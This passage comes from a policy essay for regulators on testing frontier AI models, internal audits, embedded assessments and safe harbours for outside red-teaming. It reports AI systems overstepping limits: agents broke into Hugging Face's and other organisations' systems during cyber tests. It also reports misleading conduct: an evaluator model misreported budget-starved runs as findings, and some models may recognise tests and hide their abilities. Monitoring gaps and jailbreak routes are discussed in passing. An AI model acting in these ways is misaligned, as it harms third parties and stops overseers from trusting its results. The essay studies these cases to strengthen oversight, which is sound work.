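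| True success rate | At least 2 of 20 | At least 10 of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6% | Under 0.1% |
| 5% | 26% | 3% |
| 10% | 61% | 55% |
| 20% | 93% | Over 99% |

With 20 attempts, a model that succeeds 10% of the time has about a 40% chance of avoiding the delay. More attempts make the rule much more reliable for models well above or below the cut-off, but the outcome for a model right at the cut-off remains close to 50-50. More attempts also take more compute. UK AISI and CAISI set a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt for Kimi K3, so the extra 80 attempts could use eight billion tokens. Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 0.3% to 45%.

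### Why a test can understate ability

These calculations assume that the model used its full ability in the test. Getting it to do so is called elicitation, and depends on the prompts, tools and time testers provide.

Even the software that runs a test can affect the result. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) compares five models on the same tasks under two programs, Vivaria and Inspect. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher under Vivaria. When METR ran three models on a larger set of tasks, the difference almost disappeared. Testers therefore can't apply a standard correction for the setup and have to try more than one setup.

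A model can score badly on a test because its budget was too small rather than because it lacks the skill. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra evaluated other models. GPT-6 Astra set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented the failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Human testers can make the same mistake. A report should count runs that ended because of a limit or a broken tool separately from runs in which the model tried and failed. It should also show whether scores were still rising when the budget ran out, because a criminal with more money could run the model for longer.

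A model may also recognise a test and hide an ability or behave better than usual. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the safety report published with the model in November 2026, describes more signs of such recognition than in the earlier model. These signs do not prove that the model changed its behaviour. Testers can look for a change by comparing runs with and without the signs, and by making the test environment harder to tell from ordinary use. But comparing runs may miss the effect, because a model can recognise a test without leaving any sign.

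All these problems make a failure weaker evidence than a success. If the cyber model breaks into the network once, without help or a fault in the test, it has the ability. If it fails, a better-equipped team might still succeed with it.

### Why a test can overstate ability

A high score can mislead too. The model may have seen the answers during training, which is one possible reason GLM-5.2 did much worse on CAISI's private problems than on public ones. The scoring may also be faulty. When METR revised its tasks in January 2026, it removed 15 and changed 53, generally because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors, or a model could easily get credit without doing the work.

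Such faults are common enough that a regulator shouldn't trust a benchmark just because it is well known. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, recently reviewed eight benchmarks made by others. One passed, three were flawed, and four came with too little information for a verdict (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

A model can also get the right answers for the wrong reasons. Mukundan and colleagues cite a 2018 study of models that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays. The models' accuracy varied between hospitals, and there was evidence that they could use clues about which hospital an image came from. Testing on randomly held-out images would not have exposed this, because the same clues would appear in both the training and test images. Testers need data from a different source, which for the cyber model means a network built by a different team.

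Test tasks also tend to be neater than real ones. A medical model that does well when the case notes contain every relevant finding may not produce the questions needed to get those findings from a patient. ExploitBench similarly gives the model a known flaw to exploit, so a high score is poor evidence that the model could have found the flaw.

### Benchmark scores and real work

Epoch AI has measured how much benchmark scores can differ from performance on real work. It combines many benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and also gives models tasks from its staff's work and grades the results by hand.

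*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) tested six models this way. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were nearly level at the top of the index, but on the real tasks GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more. None of the six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

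Each percentage is the share of items on a grader's checklist that a model satisfied. Hong and colleagues explained in October that a model scoring 65% has still failed the task, since a manager would reject the work or send it back. The score also doesn't mean that the model is 65% of the way to doing the job, because the items it satisfied may be the easy ones. Models did better at clearly defined work such as coding than at work requiring judgement. When asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, Claude Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart, while a human designer made a simple one.

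The 17-point gap is good evidence that two models with the same index score can differ in practice. It is weaker evidence of how large the difference would be elsewhere, because the October round had only 11 tasks, all from one small organisation whose own staff set the standard. Low marks for office work shouldn't reassure a regulator about misuse, because an employer needs nearly every report to be right, while an attacker can succeed with one working break-in out of 100 attempts.

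A single index number can also hide differences between skills. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 and Fable 5.1 164, but Fable 5.1 leads on software engineering by 167 to 164. A regulator worried about software flaws who relied on the overall score would rank the two models in the wrong order.

### Abilities that outgrow the tests

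METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes 50% of the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), puts the horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon has been doubling about every 3.6 months, a pace that would make it ten times as long in a year.

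The figure for any single model is much less certain. METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model could do nearly everything in the test, so there were few failures to show where its limit lay. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, discusses the estimate in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* and does not take the number literally.

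The human completion times used in the comparison are uncertain too. As of January, METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to test how much this uncertainty matters. Including people's failed attempts raised the time horizons by 28–47%. A consistent error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The reanalysis could not test whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks.

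A rule requiring extra safeguards above 24 hours would have been impossible to apply to Opus 4.6, because its interval ran from far below 24 hours to far above it. The trend is more useful. If abilities double in under four months, a regulator that retests once a year will rely on an outdated result for most of the year.

Work without a checkable answer is even harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Results like these depend on human graders, who are slow and may disagree. Testers can make the results more trustworthy by hiding which model produced each answer, mixing in some human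 work, and reporting how often two graders gave different marks.

### Comparing people with and without a model

None of these tests measures marginal risk directly, because they leave out what people could do without the model. A controlled study can measure marginal risk by randomly dividing people into two groups and giving both the same task and ordinary tools, such as a search engine, but giving only one group the model. Researchers then compare the groups' success rates to see how much the model helped.

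Mukundan and colleagues describe a medical study of this kind, published by Bean and colleagues in 2026. The 1,298 participants worked through ten medical scenarios, some using a language model and the others using whatever they normally would. Those with a model were worse at identifying the relevant conditions. The groups did not differ by a statistically significant amount in choosing what to do next, so chance could explain the difference. The models had done well when tested alone, but participants left out information, the models misinterpreted what they wrote, and participants did not always follow good advice.

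The study shows that a model's own score can greatly overstate how much the model helps an untrained person. The participants were members of the public answering medical questions, so the study is not direct evidence about criminals. The finding applies less to an AI agent that carries out an attack by itself, because such an agent needs little from its user.

In a cyber version, researchers could ask volunteers to break into the practice network. Suppose six of 60 succeed without the model and 12 of 60 with it. The success rate has doubled from 10% to 20%, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about minus 3 to plus 23 percentage points. The model might have added nothing, or it might have more than tripled the success rate. A developer could truthfully report "no significant difference", and an official could easily misread this as "no difference". The researchers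 would need about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true doubling from 10%.

The choice of outcome matters as much as the number of people. In a field experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students, also cited by Mukundan and colleagues, access to GPT-4 improved performance during mathematics practice, but once the students lost access, they did worse than the control group. Judged by practice scores alone, the tool would have seemed to help them learn. In the cyber study, volunteers might complete the early steps faster with the model but be no more likely to take over the network, so the researchers should decide beforehand which result counts.

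Even a large, well-designed trial covers only the people, tools and model version it includes. Students may gain a lot from help that a professional attacker doesn't need, or may lack the skill to use advice that a professional could exploit. Recruiting and testing 400 people also takes time, and the developer may have replaced the model before the results are ready.

### What each result can support in a rule

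| Result | What it can justify | What it cannot justify |
|---|---|---|
| The model breaks into a realistic practice network | A delay or limited release while the developer repairs the safeguards | A forecast of how many real attacks will succeed |
| No success in 100 varied, independent trials | Acceptance under a rule that tolerates a rate of 3% in the tested conditions | A statement that the model lacks the ability, or an end to monitoring |
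| A high score on a benchmark index | Putting the model first in the queue for closer tests | Treating two models with equal scores as equally dangerous |
| A rising time horizon | More frequent retests | Different duties for two models whose intervals largely overlap |
| Poor marks for hand-graded work | Keeping people in charge of that kind of work | A conclusion that the model is useless to attackers |
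| A controlled study that finds a clear difference | A judgement about marginal risk for similar users | The same judgement about experts, or about agents working alone |
| A controlled study that finds no significant difference | Ruling out effects larger than the top of the interval | A finding that the model adds no risk |

A rule also has to state who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose the regulator can tolerate a success rate of 5%. If the developer has to show that the rate is lower, it needs about 60 attempts without a success, so no model could pass a test of only 20 attempts. If the regulator has to show that the rate is higher, it needs at least four successes in 20 attempts, so a model with only three would go on sale.

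It makes sense for a regulator to demand stronger evidence of safety before a developer publishes a model's weights, because publication can't be reversed. If the model stays on the developer's servers, the regulator can accept weaker evidence as long as it can restrict access quickly when later results are worse.

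## Audits and assessments inside companies

Weeks before the planned release, the developer's staff use the hypothetical cyber model every day to write code and run experiments. According to the ten-page summary, software monitors this work and only a few employees can access the model's weights. Testing the model cannot verify either claim.

### What tests from outside miss

Developers often give AI agents more freedom inside the company than customers get. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* explains that internal agents may run with fewer guardrails and may be able to reach model weights, production code and the systems that check new models for safety. The danger depends on what each agent is allowed to do, which of its actions are monitored, and how soon a person reads an alert. An evaluator who sends the model requests from outside learns none of this. The developer could build a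 copy of its internal set-up for outsiders to test, but the outsiders would struggle to confirm that it matched the real one, which changes constantly.

A company's own figures can be accurate and still mislead. OpenAI reported that less than 0.1% of agent traffic went unmonitored. But when its agents compromised Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the monitors that read agents' reasoning were not running on the cyber tests involved. An overall percentage counts a harmless request the same as an attack on another company, so an evaluator needs to see which activity is unmonitored. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring requirements.

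Other developers have had similar problems. Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, and press reports described a comparable case at Meta. The companies had misconfigured their test environments, and nobody could have found this fault by questioning the finished models.

### Audit or embedded assessment

In an audit, auditors compare a developer's practices with a stated standard and report a conclusion. In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators get much the same access as an employee to the developer's systems, staff and documents, and they usually work in its offices. The two can overlap, because auditors may also work there and embedded evaluators may check the developer against a standard.

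If a standard requires a developer to monitor every internal agent, an auditor can report whether the developer does so. Embedded evaluators might find that the monitors cover every agent but nobody reads the alerts at weekends, a problem the people who wrote the standard never considered. However, evaluators working without a standard have no clear basis for a verdict, and a regulator will find it hard to compare their findings across companies.

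A regulator needs an audit to decide whether a company met a legal duty. If the regulator does not yet know what to require, it will learn more from an embedded assessment, and can use the findings to write the standard.

### The pilots at Anthropic and OpenAI

METR carried out the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems in March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several weaknesses the company had not known about. Anthropic fixed one of them in less than 24 hours. METR thought another would have been very hard to spot without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, which supports the case for giving evaluators inside access. But this was a single assessment by one person, and it covered only some of the defences. METR does not mention testing whether staff review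 alerts in time, and the plans for a follow-up were tentative.

The second pilot was an investigation of the Hugging Face incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, worked at OpenAI for six days in July and August. They had agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions the agents had, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI set the dates the investigation would cover and asked for the seventh question, on whether the test had contributed to the behaviour.

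The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of the company's own investigation and repair plans. A regulator would want to know all three before letting similar tests resume. The report is good evidence of what the agents did, but it cannot show whether OpenAI had fixed the problem.

The evaluators originally had two days to review about 285 transcripts of agents' work that OpenAI had selected. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied a broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300. They then checked the set's completeness by trying to trace 100 random messages between agents to transcripts, and found that about 10% of agent activity was still missing.

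Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the team left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement it considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. It used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits from OpenAI. The team spoke with nine of the company's researchers but could not search the infrastructure data directly or question the main model involved. OpenAI said it had closed that model to its own researchers as well.

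| Design choice | Anthropic, March | OpenAI, July and August | What *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Part of the monitoring of internal agents | Agents' behaviour in one incident | Monitoring, security controls and permissions, and model alignment |
| Information | Direct tests of internal systems | Transcripts, messages and staff interviews | Systems, staff and documents, with the access of employees who do similar work |
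| Duration | Three weeks, one evaluator | Six days, three evaluators | Continuous |
| Timing | A single exercise | After an incident | Continuous, with extra investigations after incidents or major changes |
| Publication | Public report with redactions | Public report with broad redaction rights for OpenAI | Detailed report at least every quarter, with narrow redaction rights |
| Escalation | No formal route described | Private report to the company | A named senior employee, then the board or a similar body |

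In October, METR published another exercise, which covered some of what the August report had left out. One METR employee and one Redwood employee spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents, and they too found new vulnerabilities. Both three-week exercises revealed faults that a capable security staff had missed, which is a good reason to expect more faults at other developers. However, two exercises provide little evidence of how serious the remaining faults are.

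### Choosing what evaluators examine

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends starting with three areas, one of which is monitoring. There, evaluators can follow an alert from start to finish, checking whether the software detects the activity and identifies the harm, and whether the right person is told in time to stop it. The last step needs attention because Anthropic acknowledges that it has not extensively evaluated how reliably alerts get through summarising and human review.

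Evaluators can also examine what agents could do if nobody were watching. They can check whether an agent's permissions match its task and whether staff notice when an agent leaves the environment meant to contain it. Anthropic puts only some of its internal agents in such environments, so evaluators would ask what the others do and whether they need containment too.

The third is alignment, meaning whether a model pursues the aims its developer intended. Evaluators would test versions saved during training, because a worrying tendency can appear and then become invisible before the developer finishes the model. During one phase of training, the share of cases in which OpenAI's o3 mentioned that it might be in a test rose from 2% to over 20%. An evaluator who sees only the final version can measure the final rate but cannot tell when it rose or which training caused it. Evaluators could also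 ask the company's alignment researchers whether they expect their methods to work on models three, six and twelve months from now.

To answer such questions, evaluators need to test systems, talk to staff and read internal records, and compare what they learn. For example, a policy may require someone to review every alert within an hour. Evaluators can check the logs to see whether this happens, and the people on duty may explain that they dismiss one kind of alert unread because it is usually false. But live tests can set off real alarms, staff may reveal unrelated secrets, and lawyers may have to review documents before the company hands them over.

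Written findings also create a legal risk. A US federal court made the bank Capital One hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. A developer that volunteers for an assessment may therefore create evidence against itself, a risk that competitors can avoid by refusing. Contracts can require evaluators to warn the developer of a court demand and to seek confidential treatment, but they cannot override the court. A law requiring every large developer to undergo assessment would at least remove the advantage of refusing.

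### How long to stay and when to come

A fixed period lets the company plan staff time, but the evaluators may have to leave just as they find something, as nearly happened at OpenAI. A flexible assessment continues until they have answered agreed questions, and needs a maximum length to keep it from running too long. Continuous access avoids both problems and lets evaluators check that fixes still work after the next change to the system.

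*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* favours continuous access because internal models and safeguards change quickly. The main difficulty is finding enough evaluators. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so people with the right skills may now be harder to find than money. Evaluators who share an office with a company's staff for years may also grow reluctant to criticise them. To reduce this risk, colleagues who work elsewhere can review the findings, and evaluators can rotate between companies, though each newcomer then has to learn the systems.

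When evaluators visit a company rather than having permanent access, the timing affects what they see. If the developer decides when to invite them, it can choose a month when it expects good results. A fixed timetable prevents this but gives the company time to prepare. Visits triggered by an incident or a large jump in capability use scarce evaluators where they are most useful, provided the developer reports the trigger. Unannounced visits give the most accurate picture but are the hardest to arrange, because outsiders need vetting, laptops and supervision. A regulator could get much of the benefit of unannounced visits by having evaluators vetted in advance and letting them choose the date within an agreed quarter.

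In the invented case, only four weeks remain, which is too little time to assess the whole company. Evaluators could still check the two statements in the developer's summary. They could compare the list of people who have access to the weights against the access logs, and trace a sample of alerts to the person who handled them.

As with other outside tests, a contract should settle access, security and legal protection before the evaluators arrive. It should also let them ask for more access as questions come up, and a developer that refuses should have to give them a specific reason. Concern about leaks is reasonable, since METR disclosed two security incidents in August. In one, attackers stole a key to models that were already public; in the other, they probed METR's public systems. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but the incidents are a reason to keep secret material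 on the developer's premises.

### How much assurance an audit gives

A company can call itself audited whether its auditor read a policy document or spent months checking that staff followed it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, to show how far readers can rely on an auditor's conclusion.

At the lower levels, auditors depend more on what the company tells them and can mainly assess a particular system. At higher levels, they rely less on the company's statements and assess the whole organisation. AAL-1 matches the best current practice, and the paper recommends it as a starting point for frontier AI in general. The paper also recommends that the leading companies reach AAL-2 soon, which would require more access to non-public information, less reliance on company statements and a broader review of risks across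 the company. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company. Neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet, so a regulator that required either today would get audits labelled as meeting a level they did not meet.

In an AAL-1 audit of the cyber model, auditors might test the filter but accept the developer's description of who can access the weights. In an AAL-2 audit, they would probably also check the access records and interview staff. The level describes how strong the evidence is, not how safe the company is, so an AAL-2 audit can produce a highly critical report.

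Brundage and colleagues reported in January 2026 that most outside assessments relied on public information and publicly available products. Developers that gave more access usually did so under individual contracts with undisclosed terms, and could influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessments. METR later gained much deeper access in its pilots, but each pilot covered a narrow part of one company's work.

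Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover misuse, unintended behaviour by models, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI. They also want auditors to state the conditions under which each conclusion holds, and the conclusion to lapse when those conditions change. If the auditors approved the cyber model's monitoring in March and the developer replaced the monitoring software in April, the approval would lapse.

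To keep standards up, they propose accrediting auditors and creating a nonprofit body that could withdraw accreditation. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the firms that audit American listed companies. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI, including METR and Apollo Research, which stand to gain from greater demand for audits. A regulator could still adopt the plan, but this conflict of interest is a reason to write the accreditation rules itself or have people without that interest write them.

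### What Illinois and the White House ask for

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* counts Illinois's SB 315 (2026) among the regulatory requirements that involve outside scrutiny. The law requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. They must also hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the section that contains these duties. Whether such an audit is available yet depends on when the duty takes effect and when the first report is due.

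The auditor checks whether a developer meets the requirements listed in this section of the act. If a developer publishes a weak framework and follows it, the auditor may have to report that it complies. Officials must also look to the rest of the act or later guidance to settle questions such as who counts as independent, what access the auditor gets, how soon the annual audit must finish, and whether the public sees the result.

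The federal arrangement is voluntary. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed commitments in September on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Microsoft did not sign, although its chief executive, Satya Nadella, has signalled general support for embedded assessments.

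The White House Accord originally had no deadlines, but the White House announced several after meeting with the companies on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have had an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

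Oddly, the auditor may arrive a month before the standards exist. The companies also appear to write those standards themselves. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls should monitor models' alignment in critical areas and keep them from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. An auditor could work with that aim, but would first have to decide which areas are critical and how much unexpected access is too much, and six auditors could decide differently.

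Stan points out that the accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. None of its dated commitments requires companies to publish the findings. A company could therefore meet every deadline by the end of January without anyone outside it seeing any findings. To judge whether the accord is working, an official should ask each company for the auditor's contract, the standard it names and the date of the first report, because a company that can produce only the auditor's name has done very little.

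Under both arrangements, the developer hires its own auditor. A binding duty should be better at keeping reluctant companies in the scheme, while the accord covered six large companies without legislation. Illinois or any other state could combine these advantages by requiring the audit, setting its assurance level and completion date, and requiring a public summary.

### Who pays and who chooses

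An auditor that depends on a developer for income has a reason to please it. Brundage and colleagues propose requiring auditors to disclose their financial ties, using standard contracts so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient auditor, and setting a waiting period for people who move between auditing and industry. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors, because a company that pays for its own audit can usually choose not to rehire the auditor.

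METR took no payment from OpenAI for its investigation, though it accepted the free credits. It says that its work still depends on good relationships with companies, and that it worried about discouraging them from inviting outsiders after future incidents. These concerns affected its judgement calls while it drafted and edited the report and negotiated the redactions. METR stands by its claims and conclusions. Its candour is useful to a regulator because it shows that an evaluator who needs a company's invitation partly depends on that company, even without a fee.

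Which evaluator a developer chooses also affects how much access the developer has to give. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised embedded evaluators ongoing access, desks, company laptops and permissions like those of internal risk staff. Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised employee-like access too. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the agreements do not meet Altman's promise. OpenAI presents them as fulfilling the White House Accord. They could do so and still fall short of Altman's promise, because the accord sets a lower standard.

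A regulator can give the developers who pay for audits less control over who audits them by collecting a fee from every large developer and assigning the auditors itself. This would probably need legislation. Without it, the regulator could publish a list of acceptable auditors and require developers to explain in writing why they dropped one. A change of auditor straight after a critical report is a warning sign, especially if the new contract has a narrower scope.

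### Who may publish and who is told

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's August report apart from a general description of the scope and terms. It also limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, while METR's private report had over 100. METR stated on the front page that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. Readers have to take METR's word for this, but they would know much less without the statement.

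*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that evaluators control the text of their reports and that developers be allowed to remove only sensitive material, not findings because they are unfavourable. Evaluators should state whether the cuts affect their conclusions. The developer should then publish its own response, with a date for each repair it accepts and a reason for each recommendation it rejects. Quarterly reports would match the default schedule in California's SB 53, under which the state receives summaries of developers' assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

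Some developers may agree to an assessment only with an exit clause, which lets them block the findings as long as the public learns that the assessment took place. This may bring in companies that would otherwise refuse. But developers are most likely to block the worst results, and an announcement without findings can look like approval. A regulator that accepts such a clause should insist on seeing the blocked findings.

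Publishing every three months is too slow for an urgent fault. The recommended route is for evaluators to go first to a named senior employee who is responsible for safety and accountable for the company's response. If that fails, they go to the board or a body such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and in exceptional cases to the government. At Anthropic in March, a quick repair made escalation unnecessary for at least one fault, but METR's report describes no formal procedure to follow if the company had refused. The contract should define a serious fault and set a deadline, perhaps 14 days, after which the evaluators may tell the regulator.

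### Whether staff can speak freely

Embedded evaluators also depend on employees feeling free to talk to them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* warns that staff may censor themselves around evaluators or move sensitive discussions to channels evaluators cannot see.

Suppose a safety researcher at the company that developed the cyber model talks to an outside evaluator and is then dismissed. The company says the researcher broke its rules on sensitive information and that the dismissal was unrelated to safety concerns. The researcher says talking to the evaluator was part of the job.

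A regulator could not tell from these two accounts who is right. A company may reasonably punish an employee who shares secrets without permission, even with a trusted evaluator. But if the researcher's account is accurate, other employees may conclude that speaking frankly to an evaluator could get them fired, and so say less in later interviews. Evaluators may not notice, because employees who withhold information rarely say so.

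A clear contract could prevent much of this. It can specify which subjects staff may discuss with evaluators, which documents they may share and whom to ask when in doubt. It can also forbid retaliation against anyone who follows those rules, preserve employees' legal rights as whistleblowers, and let evaluators interview people without a manager present. An outside reviewer could then check the researcher's messages against the rules. Evaluators should also report whether the company dismissed or reassigned anyone they interviewed, and include its explanation.

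### What transfers from bank examination

Bank supervisors have long worked inside private companies that hold valuable secrets. In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency keeps examiners permanently at banks with more than $500 billion in assets. The European Central Bank sends inspection teams with a set scope, timetable and resources. The bank has to give them a lockable office, and they have read-only access to the relevant systems.

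Many of these arrangements would work at AI developers. Keeping examiners continuously at only the largest firms makes sense when examiners are scarce, although an AI regulator would choose companies by the capability of their models rather than their assets. Read-only access is enough for checking logs and permissions, but not for testing a monitor. Evaluators have to run something to see whether the monitor reacts, so AI developers would also have to provide a protected way to do that.

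Certain senior American bank examiners may not take paid work from a bank they supervised until one year after leaving their agency. An AI evaluator could do as much damage by joining a competitor of the developer they evaluated, so the waiting period should cover competitors too. It should also come with decent pay, since few people have the necessary skills and developers can pay them very well.

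The examiners' authority is much harder to copy. They work for a public supervisor, so the bank does not choose them, and they need not worry that a harsh report will keep them from being invited back. METR and other private evaluators are not in that position. To give them the same authority, a government has to pass a law that grants appointed evaluators a right of entry and requires someone to act on their findings. Until then, a regulator can ask developers to accept the bank rules by contract, and should treat a developer's refusal to let evaluators report to the regulator as a finding in itself.

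## Protecting independent research on released models

Independent researchers, unlike embedded evaluators, do not need an invitation from the company. Once the hypothetical cyber model is on sale, anyone with an account can test it and publish the results, including people the developer would never have chosen.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists some of the flaws researchers had found in released models by early 2024. Safeguards had weaknesses in less widely spoken languages, and users could get around them through persuasion or remove them through a developer's own fine-tuning service. A developer's safety team rarely covers every language and situation in which customers use its models, so it will miss some flaws that outsiders notice quickly.

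### What gets in researchers' way

A researcher has to try to get past the cyber model's filter to find out whether it works. In 2024 the terms of service of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Midjourney, among others, prohibited much of this work. Developers write such terms to deter criminals, but the terms also let them sue a researcher or close the researcher's account without explanation.

Account bans are the more immediate worry. Longpre and colleagues knew of suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. The artist Reid Southen, a co-author, helped show that Midjourney's image generator reproduced copyrighted material, and Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning. Replacing accounts cost hundreds of dollars, and the company also blocked credit cards and email addresses. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the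 first half of 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). Nobody can review that many cases closely, and a researcher testing a filter sends much the same requests as an attacker.

Two American laws add to the risk. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows lawsuits over unauthorised access to a computer, and section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works. Companies have used both against security researchers. In 2024 OpenAI argued in court that the *New York Times* had "hacked" ChatGPT to gather evidence for its copyright suit.

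It is hard to tell how much research these threats have prevented. Longpre and colleagues relied on informal discussions with people who went ahead with their research, so they could not count those who gave up. They also say OpenAI often enforced its terms loosely. The people they spoke to described a subtler effect, with researchers choosing milder topics, waiting for someone else to go first, or sharing a serious finding only with friends.

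Cost also limits what researchers can test. At a hypothetical price of $5 per million tokens, one attempt at the 100-million-token limit used for Kimi K3 would cost $500. The 20 attempts in the sample rule for the cyber model would cost $10,000, which is a lot for a doctoral student.

### Models that change or disappear

A researcher who overcomes these obstacles may still be unable to repeat a result, because the developer can change or withdraw the model at any time. In March 2023, OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would shut off Codex, a code-writing model that about 100 academic papers had used. After protests, it kept the model available to researchers.

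A change to the safeguards has the same effect. After Fable 5 returned with its new filter, anyone who tried to reproduce Amazon's jailbreak would probably have failed, and could not have told from the failure whether the original report was wrong. Outside researchers also have difficulty telling whether a filter stopped a request, the model refused it, or the website cut off the answer.

Researchers can partly protect themselves by recording the exact version, date, settings and full outputs. These records only help others check the analysis, though, because repeating the experiment requires the same model. A regulator could ask developers to give every version a fixed name, announce changes to filters, and keep retired versions available to researchers for a year. Keeping an old version running costs money and may preserve a known flaw, so it would be reasonable to limit access to people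 who want to check a published result.

### The safe harbour proposal

A safe harbour is a promise not to punish people who follow stated rules. In March 2024, Longpre and 22 co-authors asked developers to offer two, one protecting researchers from lawsuits and one protecting them from account suspensions. About 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the idea.

Protection would depend on how people behave, not on their employer or qualifications. It would cover research into any undesirable behaviour by the model, including behaviour the usage policy prohibits. In return, researchers would have to:

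- test only the systems the developer's policy covers
- avoid disrupting the service, destroying data or harming users
- stop if they come across other people's private data, report it at once and delete their copies
- report flaws promptly, and keep sensitive details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days

| | Legal safe harbour | Technical safe harbour |
|---|---|---|
| Protects against | Civil lawsuits by the developer | Account suspension and similar penalties |
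| The developer promises to | Treat the research as authorised, waive conflicting terms of service, and confirm the researcher's good faith if somebody else sues | Review access requests independently and promptly, explain suspensions, hear appeals and restore accounts |
| Does not cover | Criminal charges, or lawsuits by others | Accounts that break the rules |

A developer can run the technical part in two ways. It can let universities or nonprofits approve researchers in advance, with each institution answerable for misuse of its access keys. The University of Michigan has played a similar role for research on Meta's social media data. Or the developer can keep control of access and offer a transparent appeal after a suspension, ideally with an independent reviewer. Advance approval prevents interruptions, but a developer could choose only friendly institutions. An appeal is open to any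 researcher, who may lose weeks of work before winning it.

Both protections depend on who decides whether a researcher acted in good faith. In 2024 Meta and Anthropic reserved that decision for themselves. Longpre and colleagues object that a developer can easily withdraw a promise made on those terms. I think this is their most important point, because researchers most need protection after an embarrassing finding, when the developer has the strongest reason to decide that they acted in bad faith.

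### Could it protect attackers?

An attacker might claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues reply that people could claim the legal protection only afterwards, by showing they had followed the rules. A criminal who used the cyber model to break into a hospital would not qualify, having broken the law, harmed others and reported nothing. The threat of a lawsuit from the developer probably doesn't deter many such criminals anyway.

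The technical protection is harder to defend, because an attacker posing as a researcher could use the open account until the developer caught the deception. Appeals could also overwhelm the reviewers. If one in 1,000 of the account holders Anthropic banned had appealed as a researcher, the company would have had 11,400 claims to check in six months. Asking researchers to register a short plan before they start would make the workload manageable, since reviewers could reject most false claims by checking whether a plan had been registered. Developers could still immediately suspend an account that seemed to be attacking a real target.

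Attackers can also learn from published research. That is a reason to delay publication until there is a fix and to leave out working attacks, but a poor reason to stop the research, because attackers are looking for the same flaws and won't report them.

### What developers and governments have adopted

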